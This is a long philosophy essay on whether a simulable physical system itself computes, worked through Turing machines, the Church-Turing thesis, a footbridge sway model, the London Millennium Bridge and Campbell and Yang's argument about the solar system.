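# Does a computational model of a physical system make the system itself a computation?

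## What the question asks

A computational model of a physical system is a set of rules, usually a computer program, that takes a description of the system at one time and produces a description of it at a later time. Engineers use such models to study bridges, astronomers to study planets, and neuroscientists to study nerve cells. The system being modeled is called the target system. Simulation is running the model so that its states match those of the target over time, to some chosen accuracy.

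Philosophers disagree about what a successful simulation implies about the system it simulates. It may imply only that someone has found a good description. Some hold that the system itself computes, as a pocket calculator does, and some physicists have proposed that physical things consist entirely of computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a program may well model rocks, rivers, ecosystems or planetary systems, but it does not follow that any of them performs computations. Whether it would follow under some further assumption depends on what computing is, and accounts of computing usually begin with Turing machines.

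### Turing machines

In 1936, Alan Turing described the abstract devices now called Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* follows the standard presentation, in which a machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite list of internal states and a finite table of rules. Each rule has five entries, and the first two, the current state and the scanned symbol, determine the other three: the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

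Here is a complete machine with two states, A and B, and four rules.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | A |

Suppose the machine starts in state A on a tape with 0 in every square. The head reads 0, so the machine follows the top row: it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. It reads 0 again, but in state B it writes 1, moves right and returns to A. After four steps it has written 0101, and it will keep alternating forever. The two rows for reading a 1 are never used, because the head always moves to a square that still holds 0. They are still part of the machine, since they determine what it would have done on a different tape.

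Nothing in the table concerns numbers, so someone has to decide what the marks stand for before a Turing machine's run counts as arithmetic. The same encyclopedia entry describes an addition machine in which a block of n + 1 strokes stands for the number n, so that 11 means one. To add one and one, the machine starts with 11011 on the tape. It erases the leftmost 1, fills the gap in the middle, goes back and erases one more 1, and stops with 111, which means two. Under the ordinary tally system, where 11 means two, the same marks and moves turn two and two into three, so the machine computes a different function.

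Turing also showed that one universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine if that machine's table is written on its tape. So "a Turing machine can model it" covers anything that an ordinary digital computer can model, given enough time and memory.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently, is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could work out by an effective method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

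In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to calculate, and the Church-Turing thesis is about what such a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses this because later writers have used the name for much larger claims. Two of these are that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can, and that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy separated the first claim from Turing's own and pointed out that it fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws and use messengers that travel at unlimited speed. The best-known evidence for the original thesis is that Church, Turing and others defined calculability in very different ways and arrived at the same class of functions. But they were all analysing rule-following by people, so their agreement is not evidence about physical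 systems such as rivers or neurons.

If the position of a ball can take any real number as its value, a Turing machine also cannot represent most positions exactly, because there are more real numbers than programs. The simulation claim, stated carefully, is therefore that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics. Even if it is true, it is a fact about what Turing machines can do, and it leaves open whether the ball itself is computing.

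### How a model fits its target

Take a ball dropped from a height of 100 centimetres, and a model with one rule: each bounce reaches 80 per cent of the height before it. There are two ways to find the height after two bounces. One can apply the rule twice, which gives 64. Or one can let the ball bounce twice and measure, which gives, say, 65. If a difference of two centimetres is acceptable, the two routes agree. They form a square:

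```
height in model   --- rule --->      predicted height
      ^                              (compare)
      |                              measured height
  measuring                                ^
      |                                measuring
ball at start     --- bouncing --->  ball after two bounces
```

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, built a theory of computing on this diagram. Write R for the step from a physical state to its description, C for the change that the model's rules make, and H for the change that happens in the world. For a physical state p, the square closes when

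|C(R(p)) − R(H(p))| ≤ ε,

where ε is the error that the user will tolerate. A square can fail to close because the rules are wrong, but also because R is wrong. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the fault turned out to be a cable in the timing equipment. Relativity was in no trouble.

The same square describes a computer, but the user goes round it differently. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, the user encodes them as voltages, lets the circuit run, and reads the final voltages as 11. The circuit's purpose is to spare people from working out the sum along the top edge. Horsman and her co-authors therefore hold that a physical system computes when a user relies on it to predict how an abstract process will turn out. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, adds that the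 two cases also differ in what people correct when the expected and actual results disagree. If the ball reaches 70 centimetres instead of 64, the physicist changes the rule, but if an adding circuit returns 10 instead of 11, the engineer changes the circuit rather than the rules of arithmetic.

A modelled ball and a working computer both have a closed square, so the square alone cannot show that the ball computes. On this theory, they differ in how they are used, so there must be some entity that uses the computer, though not necessarily a human or conscious one.

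A mapping is a rule that pairs physical states with abstract ones. With a light switch, up can count as 0 and down as 1, or equally well the reverse. If the physical quantity is continuous, the mapping has to group states together, for example by counting every height between 63.5 and 64.5 centimetres as 64. Implementation is the relation a physical system must have to an abstract computation to carry it out. Everyone agrees that implementation involves a mapping, but there is a long-running dispute about whether it also involves causes, functions, representations or users.

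"Simulation" also has two senses, and confusing them makes the inference from model to system look safer than it is. A universal Turing machine simulates another Turing machine by computing the same function, so anything simulated in this sense is itself a computing device. A weather program simulates the weather by producing numbers that approximately describe it, and the weather need not compute anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation notes, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process implies that the whole universe is a digital computer if "simulate" is meant in the first sense, but not if it is meant in the second.

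### Three readings of a bouncing ball

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, imagines someone who watches a ball bounce to rest and says that this is all computation. The remark could mean three things: that one can usefully describe the ball's later states as the result of a computation on its present state, that such a computation explains the later states, or that the ball's future is computed from its present and bouncing is nothing but computation.

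Müller accepts the useful description and calls it a metaphor. He reads the claim about explanation as the thesis that a complete theory of the universe could take computational form, and he doubts it because the physical facts do not single out one computation. His example is the string 000110111001. If we learn that the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs, Müller suggests, we might guess that the function is addition. That guess works (for addition without carrying) only if the digit 0 stands for one and the digit 1 for zero. On the ordinary reading, the same string gives the results of testing whether two digits match, so the digits, like the strokes on the Turing machine's tape, do not determine which function is being computed.

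Müller argues that the claim that bouncing is nothing but computation has absurd consequences. If a physical process were nothing more than a computation, any two processes that carried out the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer running a model of a hurricane would produce a hurricane. Very different devices can also carry out the same computation, so the computation doesn't determine what they are physically like. A defender can reply that a brass calculator and a silicon one perform different computations at the finest physical level, even though they give the same answers to sums. That reply assumes that there is a finest level and that it is itself computational, and a good model of a bouncing ball is no evidence for such a level.

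### Searle's three questions about the brain

John Searle drew similar distinctions for the brain in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He separated the question in the title from the questions of whether the mind is a computer program and whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations.

He thinks computers can obviously simulate the brain, in the same sense in which they can simulate weather systems, the New York stock market or airline flights over Latin America. He denies that the mind is a program. Programs consist of rules for handling symbols by their form, but minds have thoughts with meaning, and in his view form alone never supplies meaning. He also denies that we could discover that the brain is a digital computer in the way we discovered that the heart pumps blood, because he holds that a physical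 state counts as a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.

Searle's argument that a computer can simulate a brain is weaker than he supposed. He says this follows trivially from Church's thesis, which he takes to be the principle that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be characterized precisely enough as a set of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis quotes this argument as a misuse, because Church and Turing were discussing human calculation and their arguments do not support a principle about brains. A computer may well be able to simulate a brain, but that would be an empirical finding.

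Searle's list separates carrying out a computation from being nothing but a computation, which Müller's strongest reading treats as one. A laptop carries out computations, but it also weighs a kilogram and gives off heat. Searle can therefore ask whether the brain computes without asking whether computing is all there is to having a mind. He notes that many people would say yes to the first question and no to the second.

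### The inference and its missing premises

With that distinction in hand, the inference from model to system looks like this, where S is any physical system:

1. A Turing machine can simulate S to any accuracy one cares to ask for.
2. Whatever a computation accurately describes carries out that computation.
3. So S carries out a computation.
4. Whatever carries out a computation is nothing over and above that computation.
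5. So S is a computation.

Line 5 does not follow from line 1 without lines 2 and 4. Similarly, describing a bridge accurately in English does not make the bridge a piece of text.

Hilary Putnam put forward line 2 in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. In its fuller form, a system carries out a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, a system in a physical state mapped to the first moves into a physical state mapped to the second. This is the square diagram with no conditions on use, cause or purpose. The account is simple, but such mappings are so easy to find that, under it, a great many systems carry out a great many computations. In *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, Piccinini (2007) blocks the inference from having a computational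 model to being a computation by distinguishing modelling a system with a computation from explaining what a system does by the computations it performs. Line 4 is harder to defend, since ordinary computers are counterexamples to it. It could be true only of special cases, and the candidates that people have seriously proposed are the universe and the mind.

People often answer the whole inference with the remark by Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer, that the map is not the territory. This counts against line 5 but not against line 3, and Korzybski's own text shows why. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map historian's essay from Mapping as Process, documents that he also wrote in 1933 that a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory", and that this accounts for its usefulness. If a map correctly puts Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, then Dresden lies between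 them on the ground too. Later popularizers dropped this point about structure, but a believer in line 2 needs it, because on the simple mapping account implementation requires only a shared structure.

A separate argument about minds does not depend on how good a model is. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what it does in a system (what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states), not because of what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* recounts that Putnam defended this view in 1960 using the Turing machine, whose states are also defined by the parts they play in the machine's table. Computational functionalism, often summarized as "the mind is the software of the brain", is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind.

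A functionalist can deny that the relevant organization is computational, and someone who thinks the brain computes can deny that computing suffices for a mind. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini therefore aims to state these views separately, so that one can tell which evidence bears on which. If computational functionalism is true, a system that carries out the right computation thereby has a mind, whatever else it is. Computational functionalism would then do for minds some of what line 4 fails to do for things in general. It doesn't help with line 2, because a computational functionalist must still explain when a piece of matter carries out a program and when a program merely describes it.

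## Does a bridge compute its own swaying?

A footbridge is a simple test for the premise that a system carries out any computation that accurately describes it. If someone pulls the middle of a span sideways and lets go, the span sways, and the physics of this is well understood. The simplest engineering model treats the span as one heavy block on a spring. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of this kind, with damping and walkers added, to study a real bridge that swayed too much.

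### A small model worked by hand

Suppose the block has a mass of 100,000 kilograms and the spring has a stiffness of 400,000 newtons per metre, so each metre of displacement produces a force of 400,000 newtons back towards the middle. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so if x is the displacement, the acceleration is −4x. There is no damping, so the motion loses no energy. Someone pulls the span 10 centimetres to one side and releases it.

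The acceleration changes continuously as the span moves, but one can get an approximate answer by treating it as constant for a tenth of a second at a time. Each step updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

```
new velocity = old velocity − 4 × old position × 0.1
new position = old position + new velocity × 0.1
```

In centimetres and centimetres per second, the first two steps are:

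```
step 1:  velocity =  0 − 0.4 × 10  = −4
         position = 10 − 0.4       =  9.6
step 2:  velocity = −4 − 0.4 × 9.6 = −7.84
         position = 9.6 − 0.784    =  8.816
```

The exact solution of the equation is x = 10 cos(2t), with t in seconds, which gives 9.80 and 9.21 centimetres at the same two moments. The stepped model is off by 0.20 centimetres after one step and 0.39 after two, and the error grows to about a centimetre as the span passes through the middle. Shorter steps reduce the error: with steps of a hundredth of a second, the program takes twenty steps to reach the second moment and gives 9.17 centimetres.

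A Turing machine can do all this with school arithmetic. Its tape holds the position and the velocity as strings of digits, with a marker between them, and a row of strokes, one for each remaining step. To find 0.4 times the position, the machine multiplies by 4 one digit at a time, storing the carry in its internal state, and writes the result one decimal place to the right. It subtracts this result from the velocity, shifts a copy of the new velocity one place to the right, and adds that to the position. It then erases a stroke and repeats the process until no strokes remain.

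The first three positions are 9.6, 8.816 and 7.67936, and every further step adds two decimal places. By the fifth step the last digit stands for a length smaller than an atom, and after a hundred steps the position has 199 decimal places. A Turing machine has enough tape for this, but practical programs round the numbers.

### Which program would the bridge be running?

The program's step length, rounding and update order have no counterpart in the bridge. The program calculates the span's position at 0.1 seconds and again at 0.2 seconds, while the span passes through every position in between. The span's position and velocity also change at the same time, rather than one after the other.

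The order of the calculations matters a good deal in the program. If each step calculates both new values from the old ones, then after 32 steps, roughly one full swing, the model span is back on the side where it started, but at 18.7 centimetres instead of 10. The arithmetic has added energy, which a real span could not gain without a source. An engineer who saw this would fix the program.

One can also get exactly the original figures by a different method. In the original program, the velocity is always the last change in position divided by 0.1, so one can eliminate it, which leaves a rule about positions alone:

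```
next position = 1.96 × present position − previous position
```

Starting from 10 and 9.6, this program gives 18.816 − 10 = 8.816, as before. It stores no velocity, yet it will agree with the original program at every later step if neither rounds. Another program could use the cosine formula to calculate the position at any moment without working out earlier positions. The table gives the predicted position in centimetres under each method.

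| Method | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 3.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity first, then position | 9.60 | 8.82 | 9.79 |
| Last two positions only | 9.60 | 8.82 | 9.79 |
| Both from old values | 10.00 | 9.60 | 18.72 |
| Cosine formula | 9.80 | 9.21 | 9.93 |

If an accurate description were enough to make the bridge run a program, the bridge would be running both the velocity program and the two-position program, since both fit any measurement of the sway equally well. The bridge has a velocity and keeps no record of where it was a tenth of a second ago, which is a reason to doubt that it runs the two-position program. But this doesn't tell us whether the bridge uses steps of a tenth or a hundredth of a second, or whether it works in decimal or binary, and nobody could find out by inspecting the bridge.

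An engineer can find out which of these programs a laptop is running by looking in its memory to see whether it stores a velocity, how many digits it keeps and which number changes first. So this argument counts against the bridge running any of these programs without implying that laptops run none. Horsman and colleagues make the related argument that a computer simulates the model of a system, not the system itself, because the computer and the system are connected only through their abstract descriptions. Michael Kirchhoff, a philosopher of cognitive science, likewise argues that idealizations in models of the brain are not features of the brain.

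### London's Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, describes what happened. As many as 2,000 people were on the bridge at once, and when it was crowded the deck swayed sideways so far that some of them had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The vertical movement stayed within the limits predicted in the design. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

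The design calculations had left out a sideways force that grows with the bridge's own motion. A walker's sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one, and as Belykh and colleagues explain, engineers had assumed that the effect of a crowd walking out of step would be negligible. There were a few published descriptions of bridges swaying under crowds, but none that gave the size of the force. That summer Arup therefore had people walk over moving surfaces in laboratories and sent crowds across the bridge itself. The tests showed that the average sideways force per walker, F, was proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, V:

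F = K × V

The force acts in the direction in which the deck is already moving. Ordinary damping does the opposite: it produces a force −c × V, where c measures how strongly the structure resists motion. With N walkers on the bridge, the two add up to

−(c − N × K) × V.

So each walker cancels some of the damping. A small sway dies away while N is below c/K and grows once N is above it, until people can no longer walk normally and stop adding to it. This explains why the movement seemed to switch on and off as the crowd grew and shrank. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) puts the critical number at about 165. In the simulations by Belykh and colleagues, c is 29,251 newton-seconds per metre, so each of 165 people would have to cancel about 177.

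The same equations guided the repair. Arup could have stiffened the bridge to raise its natural frequencies above the range that walkers excite, which reaches about 1.3 sways per second. The slowest sideways sway of the centre span had a frequency of 0.49 per second, so Arup would have had to nearly triple it. The frequency of a mass on a spring is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so tripling it takes nine times the stiffness, or more if the new steel adds weight. Arup chose to raise the damping, c, instead. According to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000), the measured damping was about 1 per cent of critical damping, the amount at which a displaced span returns to the middle without swinging past it. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* gives Arup's target as 15 to 20 per cent for the sideways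 modes. Arup installed 37 fluid-filled dampers, most of them under the deck, and the bridge reopened in February 2002.

When the bridge didn't move as the model predicted, the engineers corrected the model by adding the missing force. They also altered the bridge, but they did so to make it safe to walk on, not to correct its output as someone would when repairing a calculator. By the time they fitted the dampers, they had a formula that accounted for the sway, but the bridge was still unsafe. Nobody would have paid for repairs if the deck had swayed less than the design predicted.

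Bridges still resemble computers in one respect. Horsman and colleagues point out that building a bridge reverses the usual order of modelling, because the engineers begin with an abstract specification and look for a physical structure that will satisfy it, as computer designers do. On their theory, though, a computer also needs a user, and pedestrians crossing the Thames are not using the bridge to compute anything.

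Engineers went on arguing about why people push a moving deck as they do. Arup proposed that a slight chance sway leads people to walk in time with the deck, which makes it sway more. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) adopts this explanation and combines an equation for the bridge with equations for walkers whose steps can fall into time with it. In the 2021 study, Belykh and colleagues argue that walking in time results from the swaying and does not start it. They compared a model in which walkers never change the timing of their steps with one in which they can synchronise weakly and one in which they synchronise readily. In all three, large swaying began at about the point where the total damping fell below zero, and any synchronisation came afterwards.

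Their explanation starts with two people who put their feet down at the same moment in mirror-image positions, so that their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck then moves left, one person's supporting leg leans further and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less, so the net push is to the left. Particular walkers at particular frequencies can have the opposite effect, but on average walkers add energy to the sway. Their explanation fits observations of real crowds better than the older one. In the most definitive study of such a crowd, only an estimated 20 per cent were walking in time with the bridge. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol once swayed in two ways at once, neither of which matched the average walking frequency.

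An earlier analysis used the model whose walkers synchronise most readily. It predicted the correct critical number of walkers and, with some caveats, supported the idea that synchrony caused the swaying. But it kept the crowd size fixed during each run. When Belykh and colleagues added walkers one at a time, as Arup had done on the bridge, the swaying began before the walkers synchronised. A model can therefore predict the critical number correctly even when people draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the walkers are stepping. It would be rash to conclude from the same success that the steel is carrying out an algorithm.

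### Modelling a system and explaining it by its computations

Piccinini's distinction between computational modelling and computational explanation applies to the bridge. A program that predicts the bridge's sway is modelling, and the computing happens in the engineers' computers or on their paper. By contrast, saying that a cash register shows the right total because it adds the prices is a computational explanation.

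Mass, stiffness, damping and pedestrians' footsteps fully explain the swaying of the Millennium Bridge. Writing that explanation as a program adds no further cause. The mechanistic account of computing, which Piccinini defends, gives a reason to treat the cash register differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account, a computing system has parts whose function is to process something according to a rule, and the system miscomputes if they break down. A bridge's parts also have functions, such as the cables that hold up its deck, but none has the function of calculating positions, so the Millennium Bridge did not miscompute when it swayed on its opening day.

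A mere model can describe the process inside a system, just as an explanation does. Some weather models predict the weather without describing the processes that produce it, but the spring model describes a process in which displacement produces force and force produces acceleration. In *How Computation Explains*, the philosopher Andrew Richmond points out that a model written in calculus can describe what a moving body really goes through, yet nobody concludes that the body is a "calculizer". Engineers also apply the equations of fluids to traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Richmond thinks that computational explanations of the brain work in the same way and don't require the brain to be a computer. He would therefore not accept Piccinini's line between modelling and explaining as it stands, though the two don't disagree about bridges.

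Corey Maley, a philosopher who thinks that brains literally compute, says in *Comments on The Idealized Mind* that the flow of heat through a digital computer is not a computational process, even though engineers model it with programs to keep the machine from overheating. A laptop could run a program that predicts how heat spreads through the laptop itself. The voltages in its memory would stand for temperatures, and the circuits would change the voltages according to the program. Meanwhile, real heat would spread from the processor to the case. If the user halved the program's time step, the circuits would go through a different series of operations. The heat would still spread by the same physical laws, although the extra arithmetic might warm the processor a little more.

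Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, offers a criterion for distinguishing a laptop's calculation from its heat flow. On his account, a physical system computes when a mechanism manipulates representations through the property that does the representing. If five volts stand for a 1 and zero volts for a 0, changing the voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer or painting it red cannot. Piccinini, among others, does not accept that computing requires representation, but on either account the heat flow is not part of the laptop's calculation. Not everything that happens in a computer is computing, so a bridge can hardly be computing merely because there is a good program for its motion.

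### What the bridge and the model share

Someone who thinks that the bridge does compute need not say that it multiplies anything by 1.96. All accurate programs for the span approximate one rule, which takes its position and velocity now and gives its position and velocity later. For an interval of a tenth of a second, the exact rule (to three figures) is

```
later position =  0.980 × position + 0.0993 × velocity
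later velocity = −0.397 × position + 0.980  × velocity
```

and there is a rule of the same form for any other interval. On this view the choice of algorithm is beside the point. The algorithms are our various ways of working out a function, and the bridge carries out that function by swaying.

This argument is much better than just observing that the numbers match. The rule holds for more than the one recorded sway. If the span had started from 5 centimetres, its position at every later moment would have been half as large. The bridge's earlier state also causes its later state, through its stiffness and mass. Counterfactual accounts of implementation require that a system would have made the right transitions from other starting states too, and causal accounts require that each state bring about the next. An idealized span can meet both requirements if its positions and velocities are suitably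 grouped into a manageable list of states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such accounts imply that every physical system performs at least some computations.

On a causal account, then, the bridge does carry out a computation, though a very simple one. It counts as computing because of its causal structure, not because a Turing machine can predict its motion. The argument doesn't support the claim that the bridge runs the engineers' program, since nothing in the steel corresponds to carrying digits or counting steps. Nor does it help explain the sway. The numbers in the rule come from the ratio of stiffness to mass, so saying that the bridge computes the rule just repeats that it sways as a mass on a spring does. Horsman and colleagues complain that "everything is computation" is either false or trivial. Those who hold that any law-governed system computes its laws can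 reply that a trivial truth is still true, but they then need some other reason to think we learn anything about bridges from it.

A pendulum about 2.45 metres long also obeys the same equation as the bridge and its computer model when its swings are small. An engineer who wanted to predict the pendulum could let the span's displacement represent the pendulum's, release the span and read off the result. Horsman and colleagues could count that as computing, because the engineer would be using a physical system to solve an abstract problem. The bridge would then be an analog computer, which represents one quantity by another that varies in the same way. But an engineer who releases the span to learn how the span itself sways has only made a measurement.

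## Does the solar system compute its orbits?

The planets' starting positions and velocities determine their later ones by a fixed rule, as an undamped footbridge's do. Campbell and Yang give the fullest argument that the solar system therefore computes in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* They start from a simple definition of computing called the counterfactual account, accept its consequence that planets compute, and argue that the philosopher Jack Copeland failed to avoid that consequence.

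### The counterfactual account

Let I be a set of states that something outside a system could put it into. Let M be a mapping from the system's physical states to abstract ones, and let M⁻¹ be the same mapping run backwards. On the counterfactual account, the system computes a function f if there is some M for which the following holds of every state i in I:

If something put the system into state i, the system would reliably end up in state M⁻¹(f(M(i))).

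In the formula, M(i) describes the starting state, f then turns that description into a new one, and M⁻¹ gives the physical state that the new description represents. This is much like the square diagram of Horsman and colleagues, except that the formula must hold for every possible input, including inputs that never occur.

A planet on a circular orbit makes a small example. Let r be its distance from the Sun in astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's distance, about 150 million kilometres. By Kepler's third law, one orbit takes r^1.5 years, so in one year the planet moves through 360/r^1.5 degrees. If θ is its angle at the start, the function for one year is

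f(r, θ) = (r, θ + 360/r^1.5)

The Earth, with r = 1, comes back to where it began. No planet orbits at 4 units, but one that did would take 8 years to go round, so it would cover 45 degrees in a year:

```
i               planet 600 million km from the Sun, at 0 degrees
M(i)            (4, 0)
f(M(i))         (4, 45)
M⁻¹(f(M(i)))    planet 600 million km from the Sun, at 45 degrees
```

If someone placed a planet there and gave it the right speed for a circular orbit, it would reach that point a year later. The same is true of other distances and angles, so on the counterfactual account, a planet on a circular orbit computes f.

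The real solar system has a more complicated function, because the orbits are not exact circles and the planets pull on one another. Campbell and Yang take the input to be the positions, velocities and masses of all the bodies at one time, and the output to be their state at a later time. The laws of motion give the function f, and M pairs each variable in those laws with the physical quantity it stands for. Nobody can rearrange the planets to try out other inputs, so Campbell and Yang imagine God's hand doing it. Wherever God put the planets, they would move from there according to the laws of motion. It doesn't matter that people can't do this. Campbell and Yang point out that a laptop would keep its dispositions on a world whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too small to press the keys.

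The same argument applies to any system whose present state fixes its later states, because M can be ordinary measurement and f can be whatever law governs the system. So every deterministic physical system computes at least one function, a conclusion philosophers call limited pancomputationalism. It is much weaker than unlimited pancomputationalism, the conclusion of an argument by Putnam, which holds that every system computes every function or nearly every one. Limited pancomputationalism, in the form Campbell and Yang discuss, doesn't extend to systems governed by chance, such as a radium atom, whose present state doesn't determine whether it will decay in the next hour.

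### Copeland's way out

In 1996 Copeland proposed that a computing system must reliably turn inputs into outputs and must have an architecture and an algorithm. Philosophers call this the algorithm execution account. In a Turing machine, the architecture is the tape, the head and the internal states, and the algorithm is the table of rules. A pocket calculator needs no tape to compute, but it must match some abstract machine that has an architecture and an algorithm.

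Copeland matches a physical thing with an abstract machine using what he calls a labelling scheme. The scheme specifies which parts of the thing, such as a laptop's memory cells, carry labels and how to tell which label each part carries at any time. The labelled laptop is a model of an abstract machine if the machine's full specification is true of it.

Matches are too easy to find if any labelling will do. Someone could record every change in a laptop's memory while a user types a letter, then label the planets' positions during some other hour to fit the record. Copeland accepts only what he calls honest models, in which the labelling is not made up after the event and also gives the right results for inputs that did not occur. The labelling of the planets fails both conditions, since it was made from the record and implies nothing about what the planets would have done if the user had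 pressed a different key. As Scheutz (1998) describes in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Copeland was answering Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Scheutz argues that a wall can meet both conditions with a cleverer labelling.

Copeland thinks it clear that the solar system has no suitable architecture. He considers an algorithm for working out the planets' motions on a register machine, a computer that holds numbers as rows of binary digits in stores called registers. One of its operations shifts every digit one place to the right, which halves an even number, so 0110 (six) becomes 0011 (three). If the solar system ran this algorithm, it would have to contain registers that respond to the shift operation, others that respond to binary addition, and so on. Copeland expects his readers to find this ludicrous. He adds that anyone who replies that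 the planets run a different algorithm must describe that algorithm and the architecture that runs it.

The register-machine argument works for the same reason that a bridge does not run the engineers' program. But it rules out only one machine at a time, and many abstract machines are simpler than a register machine.

### An automaton that matches the planets

Campbell and Yang respond to the challenge with a cellular automaton, an abstract machine made of cells that change state together in steps. In the simplest kind, the cells form a loop and each is in state 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a complete algorithm consists of eight rules, such as "011 gives 1", and there are 256 such algorithms. One of them, called rule 110, can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

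They change this design in two ways. A cell's next state may now depend on the states of all the cells. They also add an index cell to the loop that always holds a star, so that the rules can tell the other cells apart by their distance from it.

To label the solar system, they lay imaginary rulers along its axes. For the Earth's position from left to right, ruler A divides the range into a half that counts as 0 and a half that counts as 1. Ruler B divides each half in two, and ruler C divides each quarter in two, so three digits place the Earth in one of eight bands. Three more rulers do the same for the other direction. In Campbell and Yang's example, the Earth's position now and one time step later gives these states:

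```
now     * 1 1 0 0 0 0
next    * 0 1 1 0 0 0
```

Six rules, one for each cell after the star, produce the second row from the first. One of them changes the third cell from 0 to 1 whenever the whole loop has the pattern in the first row. There are 64 possible patterns of six binary digits, and each needs six rules, so the complete table has 384 rules.

The Earth's position alone does not determine where it will go next, since it could be in the same place but moving in the opposite direction. Campbell and Yang therefore add rulers for velocities, masses and other quantities, for all the other bodies, and for as much precision as one likes. They choose the rules so that each pattern leads to the one the laws of motion require, and they call the result the Solar System Simulator.

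Then they check Copeland's conditions. The automaton has an architecture, an algorithm, an input and an output. Astronomers can predict the motions in advance, as NASA does when it sends probes to Mars and as ancient astronomers did with eclipses, so nobody needs to make up the labels after watching the planets. The labelling also covers inputs that did not occur. If God rearranged the planets, the rulers would give a new starting pattern and the rules would still track what followed. They conclude that, on Copeland's own account, the solar system computes.

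They consider two replies that Copeland might make. The first is that nothing in the solar system corresponds to the index cell. They answer that any permanent fact about the solar system will do, such as its having a centre of gravity, or even its "either having eight planets or not", which is true of everything. This makes the requirement very easy to meet, but that matters little because the index cell only marks a place.

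Copeland could also point out that we can load a cellular automaton with different rules and have it play chess, but we can't reprogram the planets. Campbell and Yang answer that his account asks only about the algorithm a machine actually has. If he changed the account, they would build the rules into the machine's fixed architecture. They think the line between architecture and algorithm is a convention, because welding a switch in the off position, padlocking it and putting a "do not touch" notice on it all have the same effect on what the machine computes. A purist might object that a machine with all its rules built in has an architecture and no algorithm, but that objection would also apply to a simple calculator whose circuits can only add.

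### Does the construction work?

The labelling has a gap that Campbell and Yang don't discuss. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, gives a test that exposes it: if two physical states have the same label, the states that follow them must also share a label. Otherwise the abstract machine has no single correct next step.

Suppose three binary digits divide a circular orbit into eight sectors of 45 degrees, and the planet moves 30 degrees in each time step. A planet at 10 degrees moves to 40 and stays in the first sector. A planet at 20 degrees moves to 50 and enters the second. Both started with the label 000, so no rule for 000 is right in both cases. Extra rulers make the sectors smaller, but two planets that start in the same sector can still end up in different ones. Campbell and Yang's recipe for the rules turns each pattern back into a physical state and applies the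 laws of motion. But with a finite number of rulers, each pattern stands for a range of physical states.

A defender can accept a small error, as people do with any model, or choose a time step that suits the sectors. If the planet moves 45 degrees per step, a planet anywhere in one sector moves into the next. The matching machine counts from 000 to 111 and starts again. This works from any starting point on the orbit, provided that the planet has the right speed. A real orbit fits only approximately, but limited pancomputationalism requires only one function for each system, and counting through eight states is a function. By that standard the planets do compute, but the machine they implement is much simpler than the Solar System Simulator.

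Copeland could object to the labels instead. His scheme attaches them to parts of the system, and the first binary digit of the Earth's position is not one of those parts. Chalmers's account of implementation also requires separate physical parts for separate parts of the computation. This is a fair criticism of the rulers, but giving each planet a single cell with many possible states easily avoids it.

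Whether the simulator's rules count as an algorithm is less clear. With ten bodies, six numbers for each and twenty binary digits per number, the automaton has 1,200 cells and 2^1200 possible patterns, a number 362 digits long. Its table lists what every cell does next in every pattern. A person following the table would look up the planets' next positions without calculating them. If such a table counts as an algorithm, so does any rule that takes finitely many states to other states, and Copeland's extra requirement excludes almost nothing.

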